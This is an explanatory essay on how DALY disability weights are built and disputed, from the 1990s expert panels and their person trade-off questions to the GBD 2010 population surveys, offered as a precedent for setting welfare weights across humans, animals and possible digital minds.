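# DALY disability weights as a precedent for setting contested welfare weights

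## What a disability weight is and how it enters a spending decision

A disability weight is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much health a person loses by living with a given condition. On the scale in *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Disability Weights* (2020), 0 equals full health and 1 equals death. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published these weights and runs the ongoing Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which attempts to measure the world's ill health by cause and country. Researchers multiply the weight by the time people spend ill, then add the years of life lost to early death. The total is expressed in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life.

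Before 1993, estimates of the global burden of disease rested mostly on death rates, partly because deaths are easy to count (Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015, *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)*). Such estimates leave out most of the harm that blindness, depression or back pain does. To combine deaths and ill health in one total, somebody has to attach a number to every non-fatal condition (Salomon, *New disability weights for the global burden of disease*). In this literature, "disability" covers a week of diarrhoea as well as a lifetime of quadriplegia.

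People in global health have been setting, defending and revising disability weights for more than thirty years, and funders have used the weights to guide spending throughout. That record interests people outside medicine because comparing a benefit to humans with a benefit to animals, or to digital minds if there ever are any, requires similar numbers, and there is no agreed way to get them.

### The DALY formula

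Every version of the DALY is a sum of two parts, years of life lost to early death (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = N × L

YLD = P × W

N is the number of deaths and L is the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. P is the number of people living in a health state (a level of symptoms and functioning, such as moderate hearing loss), and W is the weight of that state. The incidence form is YLD = I × D × W, where I is the number of new cases and D is their average duration in years.

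For example, a man falls ill at 45, lives ten years in a state with a weight of 0.2, and dies at 55, when his remaining life expectancy in the life table is 30 years. His illness adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 YLD and his death adds 30 YLL, for a total of 32 DALYs. The incidence form counts both YLD in the year he fell ill. The prevalence form, which the GBD has preferred since its 2010 edition, counts 0.2 YLD in each of the ten years.

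Doubling the weight in this example raises the total only from 32 to 34. When a disease kills people young, its weight has little effect on the total burden. When a condition never kills, the burden is proportional to the weight. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) estimated fatal outcomes for 292 of its 375 causes. For the other 83, halving the weights would halve the burden.

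The formula treats weights as quantities, so ranking conditions from mild to severe is not enough. Five people who each live a year with a condition weighted 0.2 count the same as one lost year of life. Chen and colleagues explain that, for a severe condition weighted 0.92, about 12.5 years in the condition followed by death are equivalent to one year in perfect health followed by death, because 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5. They add that the weight does not make anybody "92% dead". That is right about what the number means, but the formula still implies this exchange rate, whether or not the people who supplied the weights would accept it.

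Analysts also need a rule for people with more than one condition. If they added the weights, somebody with one impairment at 0.8 and another at 0.5 would lose 1.3 years of health per year. The GBD combines weights multiplicatively instead, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

The disability weight is one of several value judgements in a DALY. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994), which set out the technical basis of the DALY, lists four "social choices": how many years a death at each age takes away, how much a year is worth at different ages, how to weight disability, and how far to discount the future. The original DALY gave extra weight to the years of young adulthood and used a discount rate of 3% a year, which reduces 30 lost years to just under 20. The GBD dropped both from its burden estimates with the 2010 edition. Of the four choices, only the life table and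 the disability weights still affect the total, although economists often still discount when they assess particular programmes.

### Cost per DALY averted

Analysts estimate the DALYs a programme averts by subtracting the DALYs expected with it from those expected without it. They then divide the programme's cost by the DALYs averted. A lower cost per DALY averted means more health for the same money, and funders can use this figure to rank programmes that target different diseases.

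Suppose two programmes each cost $100,000. The first prevents ten deaths that would each have come 30 years early, so it averts 300 DALYs at about $333 each. The second prevents 200 cases of a non-fatal condition that lasts ten years and has a weight of 0.2, so it averts 200 × 10 × 0.2 = 400 DALYs at $250 each and ranks higher on cost per DALY. If the weight were 0.1 and the patients and treatment were the same, the second programme would avert only 200 DALYs at $500 each, and the first would rank higher.

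The benefit of a treatment that eases a condition without curing it is the difference between the weights for the untreated and treated states. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) lists the GBD 2010 weights for paraplegia as 0.440 untreated and 0.047 treated, so treating one person averts about 0.39 DALYs a year. If a list of weights has no separate entry for the treated state, the calculation cannot include that gain.

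The weight can also affect the value assigned to saving a life. Suppose a programme saves the man in the earlier example at 55 but leaves his condition unchanged. He lives his remaining 30 years at a weight of 0.2, which adds 6 YLD, so the programme averts 24 DALYs. Saving a healthy man of the same age would avert 30. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists this lower value for extending lives in worse health among the ethical concerns about such measures.

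The QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is the more common unit in rich countries. It counts years gained instead of years lost, and gives 1 to full health and 0 to death. Some analysts therefore convert one kind of weight into the other by subtracting it from 1. But the two kinds of weight measure different things, and Turner and colleagues cite a Belgian comparison in which they rose and fell together, but not linearly.

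Officials seldom decide a budget on cost per DALY averted alone, since they also consider whether a programme is feasible, acceptable and fair. In its 2003 guide to cost-effectiveness analysis, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended DALYs averted as the measure of health benefit, but its later guides make the recommendation less strongly. The unit is still widely used for programmes in low- and middle-income countries.

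### Welfare weights

A welfare weight is any number that sets how much a being's condition or welfare counts when someone adds up benefits to different beings. Disability weights are welfare weights that cover only humans and, in their current form, only health. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare that a kind of being can have, and writers usually state it relative to the human range.

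Adding up benefits to different kinds of minds requires numbers of the same form as the DALY's. Suppose a donor can either move hens out of cages or treat children for malaria. For each option, she multiplies the number of beings helped by the duration and size of the improvement, much as YLD multiplies people by time and disability weight. The two totals share a unit only if the improvements do. A hen and a child may each go from near the bottom of their own welfare scale to the middle, but how the lengths of those scales compare remains an open question. If a hen's welfare range were a tenth of a human's (an invented figure), moving her across half of it would count as much as moving a person across a twentieth of the human range. A donor who adds up benefits without choosing a figure for the hens' welfare range still acts on one, because leaving the hens out of the sum has the same effect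 as giving them zero. She can avoid this only by deciding on a principle other than adding up benefits, such as a duty to her own species or a right that no total can outweigh.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Disability weights come with an uncertainty interval. In the GBD, this is a 95% range that analysts calculate by resampling the survey answers. Most of the range reflects sampling error, meaning that another draw of respondents from the same population would have given somewhat different answers. Surveying four times as many people would roughly halve this error. The range doesn't cover everything that could be wrong with the weight, though it is easy to misread it that way.

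Disability weights also depend on how the survey describes each health state. Respondents in the current GBD surveys see a short lay description that doesn't name the disease. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* gives its maximum length as 35 words. Anything the description leaves out is not part of the state that people judge. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, 2015) revised 30 descriptions, and some of the weights, including those for hearing loss, changed substantially. The presentation of time matters too. Haagsma and colleagues note that respondents give a short illness a much lower weight when it is presented as one bad week in an otherwise healthy year. Surveying more people with the same descriptions would narrow the uncertainty interval but would not correct for the wording.

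Since the 2010 edition, GBD respondents have judged which of two people is healthier, and the weights are meant to capture only health loss, meaning symptoms and reduced functioning. Welfare loss means how much worse a life goes overall. Someone who is blind may be in good health in the ordinary sense and still have lost a great deal of welfare, especially where there are few aids and little public transport. Survey data can show that people answer questions about health and welfare differently, but which question a funder should ask depends on what the money is for.

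Finally, people can disagree about whether the values of doctors, patients, carers or the general public should count, and in which countries. Haagsma and colleagues found 22 disability weight studies from 1996 to 2012. Ten took their valuations from medical experts or health professionals, and only three from a panel of the general population. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* objects that health professionals mostly from high-income countries set the early weights for conditions that overwhelmingly affect people elsewhere. Measuring how far two groups differ cannot settle which of them has the authority to decide.

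Published figures usually don't separate the four. Haagsma and colleagues found that weights for similar health states, especially mild ones, could differ between studies by a factor of two or more. The studies differed in their descriptions, respondents and valuation methods, so the cause of the gap can't be inferred from its size. The choice of valuation method also affects what a weight measures. In a person trade-off, respondents decide how many people helped in one way are worth a given number helped in another, so their answers include the value of helping, which a judgement about who is healthier need not include.

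The same caution applies to the totals. The GBD 2023 collaborators estimated the world's burden in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, with an interval of 2.57 to 3.08 billion calculated from 250 simulated values. The simulations account for error in the data and models, but they all use the same definition of health loss.

### Who makes the weights

The World Bank sponsored the first GBD study in 1993, in collaboration with WHO and the Harvard School of Public Health, according to WHO's *Global burden of disease in 2002* (2003). In 2007 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for a new round led by IHME, which has produced the GBD weights since. The Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the 2023 edition, whose collaborators state that the funders had no role in its design or analysis. WHO also publishes its own burden estimates, including *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024). Mathers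 and Stevens (2013) described WHO's approach in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*.

The main weight sets, meaning complete published lists of weights, are these:

- 1993: public health experts assign weights to six classes of severity for the World Bank's *World Development Report*.
- 1996: ten health experts value 483 health states for the revised GBD 1990 study.
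- 1997: Dutch researchers publish a national set of 175 states, with a panel of 38 medical experts.
- 2012: Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, publish the GBD 2010 set of 220 states, from surveys of 30,230 people.
- 2015: Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, publish a European set, and the GBD 2013 set pools their respondents with the earlier ones.

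Turner and colleagues report that some cost-effectiveness analyses still use superseded GBD weights, or weights that the GBD never adopted. *A systematic review of the methodological considerations in Campylobacter burden of disease* shows that studies of a single bacterium, which causes food poisoning, use different sets. Of 23 studies, 39% used GBD weights, mostly from the 2010 set, while three used the European set and several others used the Dutch one.

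## Weights set by expert panels in the 1990s

The first two GBD weight sets came from small groups of health professionals who judged how bad each condition was. Christopher Murray, a physician and economist then at Harvard, designed both exercises. In the earlier one, the experts picked a number for each class of severity. In the later one, they had to decide how many people with a condition they would help in place of 1,000 healthy people, and defend their answers to one another.

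### Six classes of lost activity

For the World Bank's 1993 report, Murray divided all non-fatal ill health into six classes. The health economist Julia Fox-Rushby reproduces the definitions in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making* (2002). Classes 1 to 4 describe how far a person can take part in recreation, education, procreation and work. Someone in class 1 has limited ability to perform at least one activity in one of these areas, and someone in class 4 has limited ability to perform most activities in all of them. "Limited" meant half of full activity, a threshold that Fox-Rushby calls arbitrary. Classes 5 and 6 are instead based on whether the person needs help with tasks such as cooking and shopping (class 5) or with eating, washing and using the toilet (class 6).

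A group of public health practitioners each chose a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and Murray averaged the numbers. The resulting weights were 0.096, 0.220, 0.400, 0.600, 0.810 and 0.920. None of the practitioners had helped to estimate how common or how deadly the diseases were. Fox-Rushby found little else on record about how the group worked.

Nobody in this exercise had to make a trade-off. A practitioner who gave class 4 a weight of 0.6 may have meant only that it was a bit worse than the middle of the scale, not that ten years in it equal six years of life lost. Critics complained that the weights did not reflect any trade-off between illness and death. Another reason Murray gave for abandoning the classes was that they did not suit children. A healthy toddler needs help with eating and washing, so the definitions would put her in class 6.

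### The 1996 protocol

In August 1995 a new panel of health professionals from every region of the world met at WHO in Geneva. They knew the conditions from their work but did not have any of them. Fox-Rushby points out that Murray never reports how many people took part, only that he designed the procedure for groups of 8 to 12. He does report that 60% were men and 40% were women, which fits the usual figure of ten members.

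Murray replaced the six classes with 22 indicator conditions, from vitiligo on the face (a loss of skin colour) to quadriplegia. Each had a short technical definition. Blindness, for instance, meant being unable to distinguish the fingers of a hand at three metres. Panellists had to picture the average person with the condition and allow for the average social response to it.

This last instruction changed what the weights measured. In WHO's classification at the time, "disability" meant a restriction on what a person can do, and "handicap" meant the resulting social disadvantage. In 1994 Murray had chosen to measure disability, arguing that measuring handicap would worsen inequalities because societies expect different things of people. By 1996 he described the weights as an average level of handicap. Panellists therefore had to imagine blindness in an average society, and no one could check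 whether they all imagined the same one.

The panellists valued each condition with two person trade-off questions and also ranked the conditions by severity. If a panellist's two trade-off answers implied different weights, she had to settle on one weight. The group then discussed each condition, and the people with the highest and lowest values explained their reasons. A facilitator challenged panellists on their choices. Afterwards everyone could revise their values in private, and the median of the final values became the weight.

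The 22 weights then served as landmarks for everything else. Murray cut the scale into seven classes of unequal width and gave each class the value at its midpoint:

| Class | Range | Midpoint | Some of the indicator conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.01 | Vitiligo on the face |
| 2 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.07 | Watery diarrhoea, severe anaemia |
| 3 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.18 | Infertility, angina |
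| 4 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.30 | Deafness, below-the-knee amputation |
| 5 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.43 | Down's syndrome, recto-vaginal fistula |
| 6 | 0.50–0.70 | 0.60 | Blindness, major depression |
| 7 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.85 | Dementia, severe migraine, quadriplegia |

For several hundred other conditions, the panellists estimated what share of patients fell into each class instead of answering trade-off questions. They made separate estimates for treated and untreated patients where treatment changed the severity. The weight was the average of the class midpoints, weighted by those shares. Fox-Rushby gives an example in which 35% of patients are in class 1, 15% in each of classes 2, 3 and 4, 10% in class 5 and 5% in each of classes 6 and 7, which produces a weight of 0.2015.

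The method is coarse at the mild end. Class 2 covers a sixfold range of weights, so if all patients with either of two conditions fall in it, both conditions get 0.07, even if the panel would have valued one at 0.03 and the other at 0.11 in a direct trade-off. The method also cannot give any condition a weight above 0.85. The published list gives bipolar depression a weight of 0.600 untreated and 0.302 treated, but Fox-Rushby notes that readers cannot tell which treatment the panel had in mind.

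### The two trade-off questions

In both questions, the panellist imagines being an official who can afford only one of two programmes. One programme keeps 1,000 healthy people alive for exactly one more year. Without it, they all die today.

In the life-extension question, the alternative is to keep N people with the condition, such as blindness, alive for one more year. They also die today without help. The panellist looks for the N at which the two programmes are equally good. If a healthy year counts as 1 and a year with the condition counts as 1 − W, then:

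1,000 = N × (1 − W), so W = 1 − 1,000/N

In the cure question, the alternative is to cure N blind people who will live for exactly one more year whatever the official does. Each of them gains W, so:

1,000 = N × W, so W = 1,000/N

A weight of 0.6 therefore requires an answer of 2,500 to the life-extension question and about 1,667 to the cure question. The same calculation for other weights gives:

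| Weight | N in the life-extension question | N in the cure question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,020 | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 1,667 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1,111 |

One reason to ask both questions is that each is imprecise for some conditions. The life-extension question is very imprecise for mild conditions, because a panellist who answers in round hundreds can't express any weight between 0 and 0.09 (an answer of 1,100 already implies 0.09). The cure question is imprecise for severe conditions, where the answers that imply weights of 0.85 and 0.9 differ by only about 65 people.

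People's answers to the two questions need not match. Suppose a panellist answers 1,100 to the life-extension question, which implies a weight of 0.09, and 4,000 to the cure question, which implies 0.25. Murray gave every panellist a table of matching answers and required them to use it to choose a single weight. This panellist could keep 0.25 by raising her life-extension answer to 1,333, or keep 0.09 by saying that it takes 11,000 cures to match 1,000 lives extended by a year.

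### The dispute over forced consistency

Trude Arnesen, then working on her PhD, and Erik Nord, of the Institute of Public Health in Oslo, attacked this step. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, argued that the two questions raise different issues and that forcing the answers to agree produces weights that are basically artefacts. They also objected to the life-extension question itself, because it led panellists to value disabled people's lives below those of healthy people. (Disability-rights critics have a broader objection to the weights, which does not depend on this protocol.)

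A panellist who believes that blind and sighted people have an equal claim to another year of life would answer 1,000 to the life-extension question, which implies a weight of 0 for blindness. With that weight, no number of cures for blindness can be worth extending even one life, yet she probably thinks that curing blindness is worth a good deal. Under the table, she cannot hold both views, because any weight above 0 requires an answer above 1,000 to the life-extension question. The published weights imply that, when the choice is whose life to extend, 1,000 healthy people count for as much as roughly 2,700 blind people or 9,500 people with quadriplegia.

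Health economists originally developed the person trade-off to bring fairness into valuation. Arnesen and Nord's correction to *The value of DALY life* (2000) restored a mention of fairness that the printed article had omitted. Someone who cares about fairness may well refuse to rank lives by health and still value cures highly, so a gap between her answers to these two questions is not necessarily a mistake.

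The designers still had a case for deliberation. Few people have ever considered how many cures are worth 1,000 lives, and their first answer may be little more than a guess. The designers chose health professionals because familiarity with the conditions makes the comparison easier. Discussion can also reveal that a panellist has misread a definition, and a panellist who sees that her answers imply weights of both 0.09 and 0.25 has a reason to reconsider. The DALY uses a single weight both for cures and for extending life in poor health, so it seems better for panellists to face that implication before they give a number than for funders to discover it afterwards.

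In 1997, Murray and Arnab Acharya reported that, after appropriate deliberation, groups quite consistently preferred to extend the lives of healthy people over the lives of people in worse health. This is weak evidence if the deliberation included the table, since the table rules out the opposite answer for anyone who gives a condition any weight. To separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of requiring consistency, researchers would have to run groups that discussed their answers but were free to leave them inconsistent.

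Five Dutch researchers answered the critique in the BMJ's published responses to *The value of DALY life* (1999). They agreed that the two questions were different and need not produce the same values, but denied that DALYs presuppose a lower value for disabled people's lives. The weights, they wrote, express how severe conditions are, and without them nobody could count a benefit from preventing or curing disability. That is a good defence of giving blindness some weight when the choice is between cures, but it doesn't help with the life-extension question, where the panellist may want a weight of 0. The two sides were closer than the tone of the letters suggests, but they still disagreed about whether one number can answer both questions.

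They also disagreed about evidence. Arnesen and Nord had surveyed 11 other participants in a workshop in Rotterdam in May 1998, where the Dutch team, with Murray's help, trained researchers from other countries in the method. The Dutch researchers replied that there had been 20 participants and an adviser, and asked why nobody had surveyed them. Arnesen and Nord answered that they had left out the organisers because they wanted to know how the trainees experienced the sessions. By their account, all six visiting teams had problems with the procedure. The survey suggests that even researchers who worked with DALYs noticed the pressure towards consistency, but it was small and run by two critics among their own colleagues, so it cannot establish how common the discomfort was.

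### Agreement with other groups

One of the five Dutch researchers, Marlies Stouthard, had led the 1997 study that produced a separate weight set for the Netherlands. Its panel was nearly four times the size of the Geneva panel but still consisted of medical experts from one rich country. The extra members make the estimate of such experts' views more precise but provide no information about other people's views.

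A team led from WHO tested agreement more directly. For *Multiple-informant ranking of the disabling effects of different health conditions* (1999), Üstün, Rehm and colleagues interviewed 241 people in 14 countries. They aimed for 15 people in each country, three from each of five groups: medical professionals, allied health professionals such as social workers, policy makers, people with physical conditions and their carers, and people with mental, alcohol or drug conditions and their carers. Each person ranked 17 condition cards from most to least disabling. Thirteen of the conditions came from the Geneva list. The ranking took 10 to 15 minutes, compared with two days for a person trade-off group.

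The new informants' pooled ranking was close to the Geneva panel's. Üstün and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 13 shared conditions, tau was 0.77. Nearly all the disagreement came from severe migraine, which the panel had ranked third and the informants eleventh. Without migraine, tau rose to 0.97, and the rankings differed only in the order of deafness and mild intellectual disability.

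The cause of the gap is fairly clear for migraine. The Geneva facilitators kept reminding panellists to imagine one continuous year of severe migraine, spent mostly in bed, while the interviewers in the 14 countries did not repeat any such reminder. The panel's weight of about 0.74 therefore describes an artificial state that hardly any patient is in, and applying it to a typical patient's whole year greatly overstates the loss.

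Agreement between individual countries was much lower than the pooled result suggests. The average tau was 0.61, meaning two countries typically put about 80% of the pairs of conditions in the same order. Tau ranged from 0.87 for Luxembourg and Spain to 0.29 for the Netherlands and Tunisia, which ordered only about 65% of the pairs the same way. For 13 of the 17 conditions, rankings differed between countries by more than chance would explain. The ranking of HIV infection varied most. Informants in Egypt and Tunisia ranked it the most disabling condition, while those in Japan, Spain and the UK ranked it low.

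The five groups of informants agreed better than the countries did, with an average tau of 0.76, but they differed significantly on five conditions, most of them physical. The largest differences were between physical rehabilitation professionals and the patients and carers in the same field. This matters for a panel made up entirely of professionals, because rehabilitation staff know these conditions as well as anyone who does not live with them.

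Üstün and colleagues concluded that the ranking of conditions was fairly stable, but that the differences were large enough to cast doubt on a universal set of weights. They also saw no theoretical reason to expect one, because paraplegia, for example, limits a person less where wheelchairs and adapted workplaces are available. They pointed out that weights cannot be derived from a ranking alone. People might all agree that psychosis is worse than depression and still disagree about whether the weights should be 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.1.

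### How much a small panel can establish

The Geneva panel's weights also agreed well with those of other panels. Murray and Lopez (1997), in *Regional patterns of disability-free life expectancy and disability-adjusted life expectancy*, compared weights between groups using correlation coefficients, and Fox-Rushby reports that these exceeded 0.9. *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the average of nine further exercises with different experts matched the Geneva results well.

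These correlations are less reassuring than they look. If one panel gives four conditions weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the second panel's weights would halve the burden of these conditions. A list that runs from vitiligo to quadriplegia also makes a high correlation likely, because almost any two groups would agree about the extremes.

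The groups weren't very different from one another, either. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* took 35 volunteers through both trade-off questions in four small groups. The volunteers included staff of the federal disease control agency and state health departments, and members of organisations such as the American Heart Association. Their answers could show whether American health workers valued the conditions differently from the Geneva panel, but were a weaker guide to what other Americans thought. The volunteers also followed the same protocol, so any bias in the questions or in the rule of consistency would have affected their answers too.

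Ten people also provide very little statistical precision. If the panellists had been a random sample who answered independently, a 95% interval for the population's median would run from about the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. But Murray had selected them for their expertise, and they heard one another's reasons before giving their final values. Discussion tends to draw answers together, so it is impossible to tell from the final values whether close agreement came from good arguments or from deference to a confident colleague. Fox-Rushby complained that nothing had been published on how the answers were distributed. Üstün and colleagues do list a mean and a median for each of the 13 conditions that their study had in common with the panel, and the two never differ by more than 0.05, but this gives little idea of the spread.

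A panel like this is good at working through a question too strange for a quick survey and finding where the question itself fails. The Geneva protocol showed that experts value cures and added years of life by different standards. Publishing the answers from both before and after discussion, along with the reasons people changed their minds, would have been more informative than the single reconciled number each condition received. Arnesen and Nord wrote in their reply to the Dutch team that Murray and his colleagues had by then accepted that the life-extension question was a mistake and had proposed a new approach. The 1996 weights nevertheless remained the basis of most burden estimates until the 2010 edition of the GBD replaced the panel with surveys of the general public.

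## Weights estimated from population surveys since 2010

For the 2010 edition of the GBD, Salomon and colleagues replaced the Geneva panel with 30,230 members of the public, and the person trade-off with a much easier question. Each respondent compared descriptions of two people in different health states and said which person was healthier, without having to say by how much. People who had never been to school could answer, but the researchers then needed a statistical model to turn the answers into weights, and that model required further assumptions.

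### The GBD 2010 surveys

Between October 2009 and June 2010, interviewers surveyed 13,902 adults from randomly selected households in five countries. They visited people at home in a rural subdistrict of Bangladesh, three Indonesian provinces, Lima, Peru, and the Tanzanian island of Pemba, and telephoned a national sample in the United States. The response rate was 93% across the four face-to-face surveys and 69% in the telephone survey. In Bangladesh, 43% of respondents had no schooling, as did 35% in Tanzania.

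Another 16,328 people answered a web survey that was open to any adult. The researchers advertised it through scientific journals, conferences, social media and their own professional networks. Respondents came from 167 countries, but 44% were in the United States and 93% had higher education.

Each household respondent received 15 pairs of health states, which a computer drew at random from a set of 108. The researchers had picked states they could describe in 35 words or fewer and that could plausibly last a lifetime. They kept short or episodic illnesses for the web survey, since household respondents might mark a condition as mild only because it passes quickly. As a result, about half of the 220 states on the final list have no household data, and their weights depend on the web respondents.

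Together the surveys produced 379,492 comparisons. The 108 states form 5,778 different pairs, and each household survey collected only about six to nine answers per pair, too few to learn much from any single pair. But each state appeared in roughly 700 to 900 comparisons per country, against many different alternatives, and the model uses all of them to estimate how severe it is relative to the others.

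### From choices to distances

The model is a probit regression. It gives every state a score for how healthy it is, and assumes that the share of people who call A healthier than B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A called healthier than B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any distance into a share between 0 and 1:

| Share who call A healthier | Distance between A and B |
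|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1.0 |
| 93% | 1.5 |
| 98% | about 2.0 |

If 84% of people call A healthier than B and 84% call B healthier than C, the model places A and C two units apart and predicts that 98% will call A healthier than C. If only 90% actually do, no set of scores fits all three shares exactly, and the regression gives the scores that fit them most closely.

The method assumes that people disagree more when two states are closer in severity. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, the follow-up paper by much of the same team, gives this as its basic intuition. The assumption works well for physical quantities, where there is one true answer and each person makes small random errors in finding it. If people lift two parcels and say which is heavier, they will split almost evenly over parcels of 1.00 and 1.02 kilograms and agree almost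 completely over parcels of one and two kilograms.

People can agree almost unanimously that one health state is worse than another even when the difference is small. Nearly everyone will call a person who has lost one finger healthier than a person who has lost two, because the second has the same loss and more. If 98% say so, this pair taken alone implies a distance of 2.0 between the two states, even though losing a second finger may add very little to the loss of health. Comparisons with other states reduce this error. If 60% call the person with one missing finger healthier than somebody with neck pain, and 55% say the same of the person with two, these answers put the two finger states only about 0.13 apart. With enough such comparisons, the model scores the two states close together and fits the direct comparison badly.

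Strong disagreement causes a different problem. Suppose half the respondents are certain that deafness is far worse than losing a leg, and the other half are just as certain of the opposite. The model gives both states the same score, as it would if everybody found them equally bad. The equal scores may be a reasonable compromise, but they don't match any respondent's judgement.

Careless answers also distort the distances, shrinking large ones proportionally more than small ones. If half the respondents click at random, a true share of 98% falls to 74%, and the distance shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.64. A true share of 69% falls to 60%, and the distance shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.24.

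Across the 2010 surveys and the later European ones, 7,810 people compared the same pair of health states in their first and fifteenth questions. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* reports that 71% of them made the same choice both times, whereas random guessing would give 50%. The same result would occur if 42% of people always repeated their answer and the other 58% guessed, although most people are probably somewhere in between. The model assumes that people judge with error, so some inconsistency is expected. But the computer drew the pairs at random, so many of them must have combined a mild state with a severe one, which an attentive respondent should have found easy to compare.

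### Placing the scores between 0 and 1

The scores have no natural zero and no link to death. They can show that the gap between states A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but they are equally compatible with a highest weight of 0.1 or 0.8. To fix the scale, the researchers anchored the scores using population health equivalence questions about 30 of the states.

Haagsma and colleagues repeated the web survey in Europe. They asked respondents which of two health programmes produced the greater health benefit for the population. One programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills rapidly. The other prevented a larger number from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems, such as those of severe heart failure. The survey software chose the larger number at random from 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

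If the people helped by both programmes would otherwise have had equally long and healthy lives, the number N at which respondents judge the programmes equal implies a weight of 1,000/N, as in the Geneva cure question. In the new question, respondents do not have to choose between extending a healthy person's life and extending a disabled person's, the choice to which Arnesen and Nord had objected most.

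The estimation then takes five steps:

1. A regression estimates a weight for each of the 30 states from the equivalence answers.
2. The researchers convert these weights to log odds, ln(W/(1 − W)). A weight of 0.5 becomes 0, a weight of 0.1 becomes −2.2 and a weight of 0.01 becomes −4.6.
3. They fit a straight line between the log odds and the paired-comparison scores of the same states.
4. The line converts the scores of all 220 states into log odds and then back into weights. For each state, the researchers average over simulated values that reflect how much its score varied between surveys.
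5. They repeat the estimation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and take the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty interval.

Using log odds keeps every weight between 0 and 1 but makes the weights of mild conditions very sensitive to the slope of the line. On an invented line where log odds = −2 + 1.5 × severity, and severity is the health score with its sign reversed, a state with a severity of −2 gets a weight of 0.007, a state at 0 gets 0.12, and a state at 1 gets 0.38. If the slope is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the weights become 0.012, 0.12 and 0.31. The mildest state's weight rises by about 80% and the most severe state's falls by nearly a fifth, even though the survey answers about who is healthier are the same.

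The equivalence question is also least informative about mild states. Its largest number, 10,000, corresponds to a weight of 0.1. For any milder state, a respondent who understands the question should always choose the life-saving programme, whether the weight is 0.05 or 0.005. Nearly half of the 220 published weights are below 0.1. If the 2010 survey used the same numbers as its European replication, those weights depend on extending the line into a range that the question barely covers.

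Only one of the four versions of the web survey contained these questions. Respondents had chosen to take part, nearly all had a higher education, and the 2013 paper describes the number of responses as small. The household interviewers never asked these questions, so Salomon and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people in different countries trade illness against death in the same way. Household respondents in Bangladesh and elsewhere helped determine whether back pain is worse than deafness, but not how many years of either equal a year of life lost.

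Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that the researchers had not validated the step from ordinal answers to ratio-scale weights, or explained it well enough for readers to judge whether it made sense. The objection about explanation is partly about presentation, since the mathematics is fairly standard. The objection about validation is harder to answer, because a test would need an independent measure of how much worse one state is than another, and the available measures, such as the person trade-off, are also disputed.

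### Old weights and new ones

The new weights run from 0.003 for the long-term effects of a treated fracture to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia. Most are low, and 58 of the 220 health states have a weight below 0.05.

Salomon and colleagues could match 126 of the states to conditions in WHO's burden estimates for 2004, which still relied largely on the Geneva weights. The correlation between old and new was 0.70. The sets agreed fairly well on moderate and severe conditions, but many states below 0.2 had become much milder, and a few conditions had moved a long way:

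| Condition | Weight in WHO's 2004 estimates | GBD 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Moderate to profound hearing loss | 0.12–0.33 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Illicit drug use disorders | 0.25 | up to 0.64 |

Under the new weights, preventing a year of blindness averts a third as much burden as before, and preventing a year of acute back pain averts more than four times as much.

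Some of the changes have a simple explanation. WHO had used a single weight of 0.17 for mild and moderate chronic lung disease, while the new list has 0.015 for mild disease and 0.19 for moderate. The researchers suspect they made a mistake with drug use. Their descriptions generally left out the cause of a person's problems, but those for drug disorders mentioned the drugs, so respondents may have rated the person's health as worse out of disapproval or because they assumed she had other illnesses. They also suspect that the description of hearing loss left out consequences such as anxiety and depression.

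For blindness, the paper points to the change from judging welfare to judging health. It also suggests that the public may see intellectual disability as a smaller loss of health than highly educated professionals do. Professionals might also have pictured the typical patient, who often has several conditions, instead of the single condition they were asked to judge. The paper's discussion gives no specific reason for the increases in the weights for epilepsy and back pain.

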